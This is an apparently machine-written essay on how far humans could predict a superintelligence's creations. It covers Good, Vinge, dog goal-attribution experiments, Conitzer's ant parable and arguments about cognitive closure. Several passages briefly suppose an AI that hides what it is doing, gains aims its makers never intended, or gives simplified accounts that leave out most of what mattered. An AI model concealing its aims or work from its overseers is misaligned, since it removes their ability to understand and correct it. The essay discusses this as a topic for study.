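# What a superintelligence might build, and how far humans can predict it

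## The question and the claim that it cannot be answered

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers have argued since the 1960s over what such a machine would make. Many of them have concluded that humans cannot answer the question. They compare a person guessing at the creations of a far greater mind to a dog guessing at human goals.

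People ask anyway, mostly for practical reasons. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) argued that fast technological progress had made many questions about the future urgent, and so proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction. Timing is another reason. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell collected cases in which a tiny cause determines a large outcome, such as a loose rock on a mountainside or a spark in a forest. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* applies these cases to machine intelligence and concludes that people have to act before events pass beyond their influence. Anyone who acts that early relies on some expectation, however rough, of what is coming.

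### A machine that designs machines

Discussions of superintelligence usually start with the statistician I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, a term that means much the same thing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than its human designers and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, takes this as the basic argument of the subject and sets out to analyse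 it.

So the first thing to expect from a superintelligence is a better one, although the argument shows only that the machine could build a successor, not that it would want to. Good had seen this difficulty a few years before. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the gifts of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it for a larger and cheaper design. He noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. Either way the result is a more capable machine, but in Good's account the wish for one comes from people.

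Good was fairly confident about what ultraintelligent machines would achieve, but he declined to guess how they would do it. He thought the first one would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, since people would probably build it in their own image. Other machines would design the later ones, and he wrote of those, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He had taken the same view in 1962 on a smaller question, how the machines would link themselves together to act as one. He thought nobody needed to work out the method, because the machines would suggest it.

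In a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. It was a science-fiction writer who turned Good's modest remark into a general claim about the future.

### The wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, encountered the problem while writing science fiction. In his story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, surgeons give a chimpanzee roughly human intelligence and a wireless link to an enormous database. Vinge thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first human with the same sort of equipment, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell returned it with a letter that began: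 "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later said he had extrapolated technology in a straight line and found himself over an abyss.

Campbell was talking about fiction, in which an author has to supply what an amplified human thinks and says from one moment to the next. An author who could do that convincingly would already be about as clever as the character. Campbell's letter does not rule out more general statements, such as that the character would probably end up rich. Vinge eventually avoided the difficulty by inventing a galaxy with regions where superhuman intelligence is impossible and setting stories in them, as he explained in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*.

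Vinge first used the word "singularity" for the problem in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. He was comparing it to a black hole, which has at its centre a point that physicists call a singularity. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down at that point. Vinge put the comparison into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, writing that the coming change would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry.

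Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years later in *Technological Singularity*, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He drew a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds, he argued, would make the coming era as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge thought that writers who tried to imagine future technology in detail had felt the effect first. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" quite close to the present.

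Vinge was worried about more than speed. He used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind running very fast and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differed in kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would gain no human insight however fast it ran. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after such minds arrived, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

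These arguments only weakly support the claim that the question cannot be answered. The writers' trouble is real evidence that nobody can portray a greater mind from the inside. The evolutionary comparison makes it plausible that the gap between such a mind and ours could be very wide, but it doesn't establish which facts about a superintelligence people could still work out.

The word "singularity" has since picked up so many meanings that some critics want to drop it. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine and finds that they fall into three main groups:

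- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- **Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves, as in Good's argument, until superintelligence results.
- **Prediction horizon:** rapid change or superhuman minds make the future "impossible to predict from our current limited knowledge and experience".

Sandberg names Vinge as the proponent of the prediction horizon. The three ideas often appear together, but none of them requires the others. Technology could accelerate for a century along lines everyone had foreseen, and a superintelligence that people built slowly, with no explosion, might still baffle them. Only the prediction horizon matters to the question of what people can foresee a superintelligence making.

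### What there is to predict

Predictions about an agent can concern its actions, their result, its means or its aims. Suppose a family with a cold house hires a heating engineer. They cannot foresee her actions, such as which floorboard she will lift first or where she will drill. They can predict with some confidence that the rooms will be warm by the weekend. They can also predict a fair amount about her means, the tools she will use and the structures she will build along the way, because any heating system needs a source of heat and some way to move it around the house. They may never learn her aims, meaning what she ultimately wants, which might be to do work she loves or to save for a boat.

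The family can predict the result while knowing almost nothing about the engineer's aims, but only because they hired her and will pay her when the rooms are warm. We have no such assurance about a machine that nobody hired, or one whose training gave it aims its makers never intended. To predict the results, we then have to guess the machine's aims. The means may be easier to predict, since engineers with very different aims would all need pipe.

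Understanding a creation once it exists is different from foreseeing it. The family could never have designed the system in their cellar, but they can follow most of the engineer's explanation of it. Their cat never will. Vinge put great weight on this difference. He told Lightspeed that if a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, Twain would get up to speed in a day or two, but that nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. He argued that people could understand the unexpected consequences of past inventions once they came, but would not be able to understand the consequences of superhuman intelligence.

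The claim has two parts. One is that people cannot foresee the creations of a greater mind, and the other is that they could not understand those creations even with an explanation. Either could be true without the other. For example, people may be able to follow a mathematical proof that nobody anticipated. A sailor might correctly predict that next year's machine will forecast storms better than this year's, but never understand how it does so.

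### A weak claim and a strong one

Writers who call a superintelligence unpredictable may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that people cannot foresee details, such as its exact actions, its particular designs, or the principles that Good declined to guess. The strong claim is that people can know nothing about what lies past the horizon. Vinge often used the language of the strong claim. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, now in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

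The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) later applied the same kind of distinction to the whole debate, sorting thinking about the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. He noted that the core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, if someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long trend towards more powerful computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, they have given up the strong version of the horizon, which holds that the future after that point is unpredictable.

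Vinge did not hold to this claim in practice either. In the 1993 essay, he expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at rates far beyond speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and keep components of roughly human intelligence for lesser jobs. These are predictions about means, and they concern the period after superintelligence arrives, which the claim says we cannot predict. Vinge also compared humanity to someone about to set off an avalanche, who can choose the starting conditions even if the right nudge is hard to identify. Trying to choose well makes sense only if some starting conditions lead more reliably than others to an outcome people could live with.

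Vinge came close to saying so in 1998. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea; thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. In a message that Hanson (1998) posted for him under the title *Singularity*, Vinge summarized his position. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked speculation about the world that would follow. Hanson, who was one of the critics, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked to use the word.

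In another message that Hanson passed on, Vinge also conceded that a person who became greater than human would see something more like a horizon than a singularity. The limit on prediction therefore applies to people with minds like today's, but not necessarily to anyone who gets smarter along with the machines.

One well-supported prediction about a superintelligence is enough to refute the strong claim, and Vinge's critics offered several, though none of them refutes the weak claim. The harder questions, which fall between the two claims, are whether people can predict a superintelligence's results, means and aims when they cannot predict its actions, and whether they could follow an explanation of its finished work.

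As of December 2026, parts of this are no longer hypothetical. AI systems have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research there, so they already help design their successors. But no system yet outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, none carries out the whole cycle Good described without people, and nobody has seen what a superintelligence would make if left to itself. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and four years of that period remain.

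Several kinds of evidence bear on how far human foresight reaches. Psychologists have tested what dogs work out about human goals, which helps check the common comparison between dogs facing humans and humans facing a superintelligence. Philosophers have argued over whether human understanding has limits, and logicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about when one agent can predict another. Some writers reason from the goals an unknown mind would probably have. Physicists can say what the known laws of physics allow anyone to build, and astronomers have searched the sky for signs that someone has built it. Present AI systems are not superintelligent, but they provide more direct evidence through their results on tasks people set and the things they make when nobody sets a task. The record of past forecasts about technology and AI is also evidence, and it includes forecasts by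 people who were as confident as Vinge.

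## Animal experiments: what dogs work out about human goals

The best-known comparison of people to dogs comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. In the popular version of the quotation, Shannon visualizes a time when people will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and immediately adds that he is rooting for the machines. The quotation comes from an interview in the August 1987 issue of *Omni*. In the slightly different text of the interview in Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon*, the two remarks are a few questions apart. Shannon said "I am rooting for machines" when Liversidge asked whether it was depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. He made the comparison to dogs after Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and that he saw no limit to what machines might become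 able to do.

So Shannon was talking about ability, and perhaps about companionship. He did not say that people would be unable to guess what the robots were trying to do. Vinge's comparison goes further, because his goldfish could not follow even an explanation of the human world. A goldfish is also a harsher choice than a dog, since few people think goldfish understand anything about human affairs.

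The dog comparison came up again in a conversation between the podcast host Steven Bartlett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has also published a proof that people cannot consistently predict the exact actions of a smarter system. In this version, a French bulldog can predict its owner's comings and goings but has no idea what a podcast is. This version is more careful than the others because it includes something the dog gets right.

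Written out as an argument, the comparison usually runs like this:

1. Dogs cannot work out what humans are trying to do or what humans will make.
2. A superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to dogs.
3. Therefore humans cannot work out what a superintelligence will try to do or make.

Several groups of psychologists have tested the claim about dogs since 2014. Nobody can yet test whether humans would be in the same position with a superintelligence, so we have to consider how much dogs and humans have in common as forecasters.

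### Two objects and a swap

The psychologist Amanda Woodward devised the standard test in 1998 for babies, who, like dogs, can't say what they expect. *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026) describes how it works. A baby watches a human hand repeatedly reach out and grasp one of two toys, say the one on the left, until the baby loses interest and looks away sooner, which psychologists call habituation. The experimenter then swaps the toys. Next, the hand either reaches right and grasps the same toy, or reaches left as before and grasps the other one. The experimenter times how long the baby looks, on the assumption that babies look longer at what surprises them.

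The swap makes the test informative because, until then, a baby who expects the hand to go left and a baby who expects it to go for the bear expect the same movement. Woodward found that babies from about five months looked longer when the hand took a new toy, but not when it took a new path to the old one. When a rod reached for the toys, the babies looked longer at the new path. They seemed to treat the hand as going for a toy and the rod as merely moving along a line.

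Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde (2014) applied the method to dogs in *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* They randomly assigned 52 pet dogs to two groups. One group watched a woman come through a door, crouch beside either a globe or a watering can, and touch it repeatedly while looking at it. The other group watched a black box slide up to one of the objects and bump into it. An experimenter hidden behind a curtain pushed the box with a long stick. Each trial ended when the dog had looked away for two seconds, or after twelve seconds at most. The trials continued until the dog's total looking time over three consecutive trials fell below half of its highest three-trial total, which took a median of nine trials. The researchers then swapped the positions of the globe and the watering can.

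The usable data came from 40 dogs, 19 of which had seen the woman and 21 the box. Near the end of the repetitions, dogs watched the woman for an average of 2.7 seconds. When she went to the usual spot and touched the other object, they watched for 6.5 seconds. When she crossed to the new spot to touch her usual object, they watched for about 4 seconds, an increase that could be due to chance. With the box, dogs watched longer for a new path (5.6 seconds) than for a new object (4.1 seconds), but that difference was not statistically reliable.

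The dogs appeared to expect the woman to go for her object wherever it stood. But this result depends on averaging three trials of each kind. On the first trial alone, the dogs watched the woman for about as long whichever thing she did, possibly because any change was new to them at that point and the novelty hid the difference. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues raise another explanation. Pet dogs know that when a person picks up something new, food or a game may follow, so they may have been watching the new object in hope of either. The researchers could not rule this out, but they note that very few dogs inspected the objects once they were free to.

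Lonardo, Völter and colleagues in Vienna (2024) looked for the same expectation with an eye-tracker and did not find it. In *Do dogs preferentially encode the identity of the target object*, thirteen dogs trained to lay their heads on a chinrest watched videos of a human hand or a mechanical claw grasping one of two toys three times. The toys then changed places, and the video stopped with the hand or claw midway between them, to test where the dogs looked before the action was complete. The dogs showed no preference for the toy the hand had been taking. They tended to look at whichever toy was higher on the screen.

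The team suspected that the videos were too fast and the layout awkward, so they made slower ones with the toys side by side. In these, a person walked up to a toy and kicked it, or a self-propelled box rolled up and bumped it. Nineteen dogs took part, including eleven from the first experiment. After the toys swapped places, while the person was still standing between them, only eleven dogs looked at either toy. Three looked first at her usual toy, and eight looked first at the one now in the usual place. With the box, eight dogs looked first at each toy. None of these results was distinguishable from chance. However, the dogs' pupils were larger when the person or box took a new path than when it approached a new toy. Pupils tend to widen when something violates an expectation, so if these dogs expected anything, they expected the person or box to go to the same place.

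This is weaker evidence against the 2014 finding than it seems. Lonardo and colleagues calculated that their sample was probably too small to reveal even a large effect on the dogs' first looks. Their dogs seldom looked ahead, perhaps because dogs' eyes move more slowly than human eyes, or because dogs have better peripheral vision and so less need to look ahead. The method has also given inconsistent results with babies, its original subjects. When several laboratories jointly repeated the version for babies that measures looks ahead, the babies anticipated the path rather than the toy. A year before the Lonardo study, the same Vienna group had reported that dogs can predict which object a person will kick, once the movement is under way.

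The newest and largest of the three studies went back to a real room. Gedai and colleagues used 80 dogs in four groups of twenty, and gave each group a different character to watch:

- a woman who strolled about the room;
- a gadget that came when a person called it, stayed on command and received petting and praise, much as a dog would;
- a gadget that started, stopped and changed speed by itself;
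- a gadget that moved at constant speed and whose starts, stops and turns were hidden behind screens.

The gadgets were a remote-controlled car under a black cover and a small rolling robot. After this introduction, the character went about ten times to the same one of two household objects, for example always to a watering can and never to a lamp. The researchers then swapped the objects. They had also built a short corridor of screens that forced the character to move straight ahead at first, so the dogs briefly saw it moving before they could see which way it would turn.

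At that moment on the first trial after the swap, the dogs looked more at the character's usual object than at the other one. In later trials, when the character took its old path and so arrived at the wrong object, the dogs looked longer at the object it had passed over. Both differences were far larger than chance would likely produce. Neither depended on whether the character was a woman or a gadget, or on how the gadget had behaved in the introduction.

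The last of these findings surprised the researchers, who had included the constant-speed gadget as a control. They think the control failed because the gadget also set off and turned with nothing visibly pushing it in the main part of the experiment, so the dogs may have changed how they saw it. Without a clearly lifeless mover for comparison, the experiment cannot show that dogs attribute goals only to things that seem alive. The dogs may only have learned to associate a mover with a particular watering can. They also rarely looked ahead. The team's statistical model classed about four fifths of those measurements as zeros of the kind that arise when a dog is not looking at the objects.

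Differences in method may explain why the three studies disagree. In the two experiments with live scenes, the dogs typically saw nine or ten repetitions and came to expect the person to go for the same object, while in the video experiment they saw only three and did not. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has yet varied the number of repetitions and the use of video separately. The results for moving boxes and gadgets are harder to reconcile, since the dogs in the 2014 study followed the box's path and those in the 2026 study expected the gadgets to keep to the same object. For people, though, the evidence on balance suggests that a dog that has watched someone long enough expects them to reach a certain end point, even by a route it has never seen.

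The dogs predicted a result without predicting the exact action, which is more than the usual argument allows. But their prediction was very shallow. The woman in the Milan laboratory was crouching beside a globe because she and her colleagues wanted to publish a paper on canine psychology. The dogs were right about the globe, but there is no reason to think they knew what a globe or a scientific paper is.

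### Refusals and accidents

Researchers have also tested whether dogs can tell what a person is trying to do when the attempt fails. When an action succeeds, a dog could be reacting to the outcome or to the intention behind it, and failed attempts help separate the two. If a person withholds food on purpose in one case and fails to deliver it by accident in another, the dog gets no food either time, so any difference in its behaviour must come from something other than the outcome.

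Psychologists had used the "unwilling or unable" method with human infants, chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, horses and three African grey parrots before anyone tried it on dogs. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, used it to test 51 dogs. An experimenter sat behind a transparent partition and passed treats to the dog through a gap, then stopped in one of three ways. She pulled the treat back with a "ha-ha!" and put it down in front of herself, let it slip with an "oops!" just before it reached the gap, or, after a colleague had closed the gap, pushed the treat against the barrier, said "oh!" and put it down. The treats always ended up on her side, and the dogs had learned beforehand that they could walk round the partition.

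The researchers expected dogs to wait longer before fetching food that a person had refused them than food the person had meant them to have, and they did. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time across the three situations came after the refusal, 32% after the clumsy drop and 25% after the blocked gap. A few dogs also sat, lay down or stopped wagging, mostly when the experimenter refused.

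A dog could have reacted to the tone of exclamations like "ha-ha!" and learned nothing from the hand. *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) removed the exclamations. The experimenter wore a mask, kept a neutral face and said nothing during the trials. She offered sausage through holes in a clear panel, which this time the dogs could not get around. For thirty seconds she teased the dog with the sausage, dropped it repeatedly, or pressed it against a sheet that covered the holes. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and tested 48 dogs. To guard against biased scoring, they also used a machine-learning system to track each dog's position from eight cameras.

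The dogs couldn't reach the food, so waiting near the panel suggested that they still hoped to get it. They stayed there longest when the experimenter was clumsy. When she teased them, they wandered off more, looked away from her more often, and spent more time sitting or lying down. They wandered off most when the holes were covered, but they sometimes went to the side fences, where the sausage might have fit through the wire mesh. A second experiment with 48 other dogs replicated the main difference between teasing and clumsiness.

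So dogs reliably react differently to a refusal and an accident, but it is unclear whether they understand the difference. Völter and colleagues say only that the dogs acted "as if" they understood certain intentions, and they point out that a pet dog has had years to learn that it often gets to eat dropped food but not food that a hand snatches away. Schünemann and colleagues raise the same possibility about the dogs in their own study. This uncertainty doesn't matter much for the comparison with superintelligence, because a dog can predict people by rules of thumb without understanding their intentions. But those rules work only in situations like the ones where the dog learned them, so they wouldn't help it predict a new kind of human behaviour.

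### Plans for later

All of these experiments concern only what a person is doing at the moment. Schünemann and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between two kinds of intention. An intention in action guides what someone is doing now, as in "I'm walking the dog now". A prior intention commits someone to a future action, as in "I will walk the dog tomorrow". The researchers think dogs are much more likely to recognize intentions in action than prior intentions. They note that some scholars doubt that non-human animals can form prior intentions themselves, let alone attribute them to others.

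None of the five studies tests whether a dog can tell that a person has a plan. The closest is the last part of the second experiment by Völter and colleagues. One woman had done the teasing and another, the clumsy one, had done the dropping. Afterwards both came out from behind the barrier and stood still. If the dogs had concluded that one woman was generous and the other mean, they might have favoured the generous one. They went first to the clumsy woman 47% of the time, and when the two women then pointed at different bowls, they chose hers 46% of the time. Both figures are consistent with chance, so the dogs gave no sign of carrying anything about either woman's intentions into the new situation. The team offers several possible reasons, including that the demonstrations may have been too short, and that neither woman may have seemed worth avoiding because both had also handed over plenty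 of sausage between trials.

Dogs also find goals harder to read when the goals are less visible. In their review of earlier work, Schünemann and colleagues report that dogs help a person reach a goal only if the person communicates it openly or the dog finds the goal attractive too. Later researchers have also proposed a simpler explanation for a famous case of apparent insight. Dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw while it held a ball in its mouth, and they later used their own mouths, as if they understood that the other dog had used its paw only because its mouth was full. When the other dog's mouth was empty, they copied the paw. The later researchers suggested that the ball had distracted the watching dogs, so they missed what the paw was doing.

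This is consistent with the bulldog knowing when its owner will come home. If the owner comes back at six every evening, the dog can learn to expect this from the pattern alone, without thinking of the owner as having made plans.

The claim about dogs in the original argument is therefore too strong. Dogs can often tell what a person is after in the next few seconds, and they learn routines, but they lack the concepts for most of the things that human plans are about. If humans would be to a superintelligence as dogs are to humans, the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that people could expect to recognize some of the machine's immediate aims and regular habits but would miss the purpose that tied them together. They might see, for instance, that it kept bringing a certain metal to a certain place, and correctly predict that it would find another route if they closed the road, without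 being able to conceive of what the metal was for.

### Judging by an ant's concepts

It is hard to imagine lacking a concept, because people can already think of any example they give. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer gets around this difficulty by making humans the greater mind. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with ants' interests, so that humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He then writes a series of short memoirs by humans who live under different versions of this arrangement.

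In one memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near. An ant would recognize both as good work. The humans never study disease, which an ant could not have asked them to do. When colonies start to die, the humans are not especially troubled and keep building bridges. In another memoir, the humans have a drive that makes killing anteaters deeply satisfying, so they breed anteaters on vast farms. They drop each one right beside a colony and spear it, usually before it has eaten many ants.

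An ant forecasting these farmers' behaviour might well have predicted, correctly, that they would kill a great many anteaters. But it would have missed the farms, which the ants would most have wanted to know about, and which Conitzer supposes nobody could explain to them even afterwards. Similarly, a human forecast that a superintelligence will protect us from disease might prove accurate and still leave out nearly everything that was going on.

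Restricting what the humans may do does not solve the ants' problems either. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is, but they cannot explain a fungus. If they may only take actions that an ant would recognize, they can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they cannot use an antifungal drug. If they may do anything that leaves the ant hill itself unchanged, they cover Mars with laboratories and protect the Earth from meteorites for the ants, who do not know that planets exist. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after much controversy, that ants would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact for the Council to discover, since an ant that could understand the offer would have to be a very different creature.

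These stories are no evidence that a superintelligence would be so far ahead of people. Conitzer suspects that many researchers working on controlling advanced AI have a more modest machine in mind, such as one that is much faster than people or better at engineering but understands the world less well in some respects. People would not be in the ants' position with a machine like that. But the stories illustrate a problem that the dog experiments could not. The experimenters could check whether a dog's expectation was correct because they knew both the dog's options and their own. A lesser mind can check its forecasts only against its own concepts, so it may keep judging them correct when they are wrong.

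### Are humans in the dog's position?

Dogs have several handicaps as forecasters that people do not share. They have no language, so a dog cannot ask what a globe is for or pass on what it has noticed about globes. They have no science and keep no records, so each dog can draw only on what it has seen in its own life. Hanson has made a similar reply to Vinge, arguing that language makes humans different in kind from other animals. People can also set up experiments to find out what another mind wants, which no dog has done. Woodward swapped two toys to learn what was going on in minds that could not tell her, and people could run similar tests on a machine and on thousands of copies of it.

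Dogs also did not design humans, whereas people build AI systems, decide how to train them and can look inside them. That should give the designers some knowledge of what a system is likely to do, though how much is uncertain, since training can produce aims that nobody intended. Conitzer concedes that his comparison of humans and ants has this weakness, because both evolved, while people make AI. He sets the problem aside because he is asking only what a world with aligned superhuman minds would look like, not how to get there. Anyone who uses the comparison to argue that people cannot foresee what a superintelligence would create has to address the problem, because how the system was made is one of the main things people could base a prediction on.

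In other respects, dogs have the easier task. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues put the shared history of dogs and humans at roughly 30,000 years, and some researchers think evolution has fitted dogs to human company. A pet dog also spends its life watching people do much the same things every day. Dogs and people both get hungry, need sleep and like company, so a dog can sometimes correctly predict what its owner wants from what it would want itself. Humans would have no such long acquaintance with a superintelligence, and might share no needs with it. A superintelligence might also have reasons to hide what it was doing, which dog owners seldom have.

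Some of these differences suggest that people would predict a superintelligence better than dogs predict their owners, and others suggest they would do worse. The animal research doesn't show how to weigh them. Dogs predict some of what their owners do, so some prediction is possible across a large gap in intelligence. But this doesn't show how wide the gap between people and a superintelligence would be, or whether asking questions would close part of it. Unlike a dog, a person could ask the machine what the metal was for, but the answer would be useful only if it was honest and a human could understand it.

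## Philosophical argument: whether human understanding has a ceiling

Suppose the machine honestly explains what the metal is for, going back over any point as often as the listener likes. Vinge's goldfish comparison implies that the listener still wouldn't understand. That depends on whether human understanding has a ceiling, which philosophers were arguing about long before anyone worried about AI.

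In *A sliver of reality* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its metal food can began as rock, or that the white lines across the sky come from machines that also began as rock. He wonders whether the dog could have any way of knowing that such ideas exist, and whether people are missing ideas in the same way.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which nobody has solved yet but people could, from mysteries, which human minds will never solve. The philosopher Colin McGinn adopted these terms and, in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, called the limit that creates mysteries "cognitive closure". A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. Dogs, for example, are cognitively closed to the properties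 of electrons.

This is a demanding definition. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find three conditions in it. The obstacle must lie in the mind, so the region beyond the visible universe doesn't count, because no being in our position could observe it. The obstacle must also hold in principle, and it must be complete, so that people cannot arrive at any true theory. By this definition, people would not be cognitively closed to a machine's invention just because it took two centuries to explain.

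McGinn's main example is consciousness. He believes there is an ordinary scientific account of how a brain produces experience, but that humans cannot reach it. People understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws that relate the parts, and he argues that conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in that way. He thinks free will, the self and meaning have baffled philosophers for the same reason. Jerry Fodor summarized McGinn's diagnosis in a review for the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*. Either we are not smart enough for the problem or we are "smart in the wrong way", which may amount to the same thing.

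If McGinn is right, a superintelligence that forms concepts differently from humans might know how brains produce experience and build things that depend on that knowledge. People could then look at those things without being able to understand them, like Wolpert's dog looking at its can.

Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn's evidence is mostly bafflement. They separate having a true theory of something from having an intuitive grasp of the theory, and show that people can have either without the other. For centuries astronomers had a good grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, but the system was false. Physicists can use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately, though hardly anyone can make intuitive sense of a particle being in two places at once. McGinn has shown at most that people lack a grasp of how the brain produces experience.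 To show that the true theory is out of reach, he would have to rule out every possible future science, and Vlerick and Boudry complain that he hardly looks at present science. They claim only that this argument for closure fails, and admit they have not shown that the human mind is free of it.

Vlerick also objects elsewhere that people who argue from the limits of the brain confuse what a mind can do unaided with what it can do with help. A child with a pencil can multiply two twenty-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, and astronomers study radio waves, which no human has an organ to sense. Tools and culture therefore take people well past the limits of their biology, though neither example shows that tools can give people an entirely new kind of concept.

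If Vlerick and Boudry are right, an engineer with the right equations might be able to predict what a superintelligence's device would do, repair it and say which change would stop it, without feeling that she saw why it worked. That kind of understanding would be enough for many practical purposes, including most questions about safety.

### What a paramecium cannot ask

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) accepts that tools and culture have enormously enlarged what people can do, but doubts that they have added any wholly new kinds of mental ability. He gives several reasons to expect a ceiling on human understanding.

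Evolution gives one reason to expect a ceiling. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should leave a species with no more intelligence than is useful for its way of life. If a full understanding of reality takes some ability that was neither useful to omnivores on the African savanna nor a by-product of something useful, we would not have it. But by the same reasoning, humans should be unable to do quantum physics, which was no use on the savanna either. Some useful abilities evidently produced others as by-products, and nobody knows how much those others allow us to understand. Wolpert treats this as one of the main puzzles of his essay.

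Wolpert also makes a statistical argument, which he calls crude. Billions of species have lived on Earth, and every one we can judge has lacked the abilities needed to understand reality fully. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting the next case from earlier ones. After *n* failures in *n* trials, it puts the chance of another failure at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion species, that gives humans about one chance in a billion of being the exception. But the rule works only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. Wolpert counts the other species as deficient because they couldn't understand human science, and humans differ from them in exactly that ability.

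Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every statement and proof that mathematicians have written is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Physical theories and human language have the same form. He suggests that mathematics may seem to fit reality so well because people notice only the parts of reality that it fits. He compares thinkers who consider it lucky that human language can capture the laws of nature to an ant that feels lucky because it can express the rules of the universe in scent trails.

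As Wolpert acknowledges, mathematicians study infinitely long sentences, but they define and reason about them using finite ones. He concludes that mathematicians can only refer to such things, not hold them in mind. For many purposes, though, referring to them is enough, as when mathematicians prove theorems about infinite sets, which nobody can picture.

Wolpert's deeper worry is that there may be ideas, as basic as question and answer, that are necessary for understanding the world but that humans cannot conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot understand our questions about reality or even form the idea of a question. He excludes facts that people know they cannot find out, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had, because we can still describe them.

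Wolpert points out that his own essay is a finite string of symbols. If such strings can leave out most of reality, they may leave out something that refutes the essay. He answers by comparing his position to that of mathematicians after Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that no consistent mathematical system above a certain strength can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians still trust their theorems, because the bare possibility of a hidden contradiction is not a reason to disbelieve a proof. This is a fair answer, but his opponents can use the same reasoning to argue that the bare possibility of an inconceivable idea is no reason to believe one exists. To give such a reason, Wolpert has to rely on the arguments from evolution and from other species, and both have gaps.

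### A machine that talks down

In *Golem XIV* (1981), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined conversation across such a gap. The American military spends a fortune on ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy, but one of them, Golem XIV, has no interest in the subject. It goes to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and lectures to scientists about human evolution and its own nature, among other things. It can adopt whatever personality suits a conversation, and it has to simplify its thoughts to talk to people. In its last lecture, it describes intelligence as a series of levels separated by zones of silence. A mind that crosses one of these zones to reach a higher level loses touch with the minds below. Golem eventually stops speaking, and nobody can establish why.

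Golem's listeners can follow much of what it says, but they cannot tell how much it has left out. Good teachers leave out what a class could not follow, and the class may think it has understood the subject. Similarly, a superintelligence could give people a simple, true account of its work that left out most of what mattered, and they might never suspect that they had reached a ceiling on their understanding.

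The novel is not evidence that Golem's levels exist. Lem wrote every word of the lectures, so they contain only what a human could think of. John Campbell had objected that nobody can write the story of a greater mind, and Lem got around this by having the machine talk down to its audience.

### Hanson, Vinge and the goldfish

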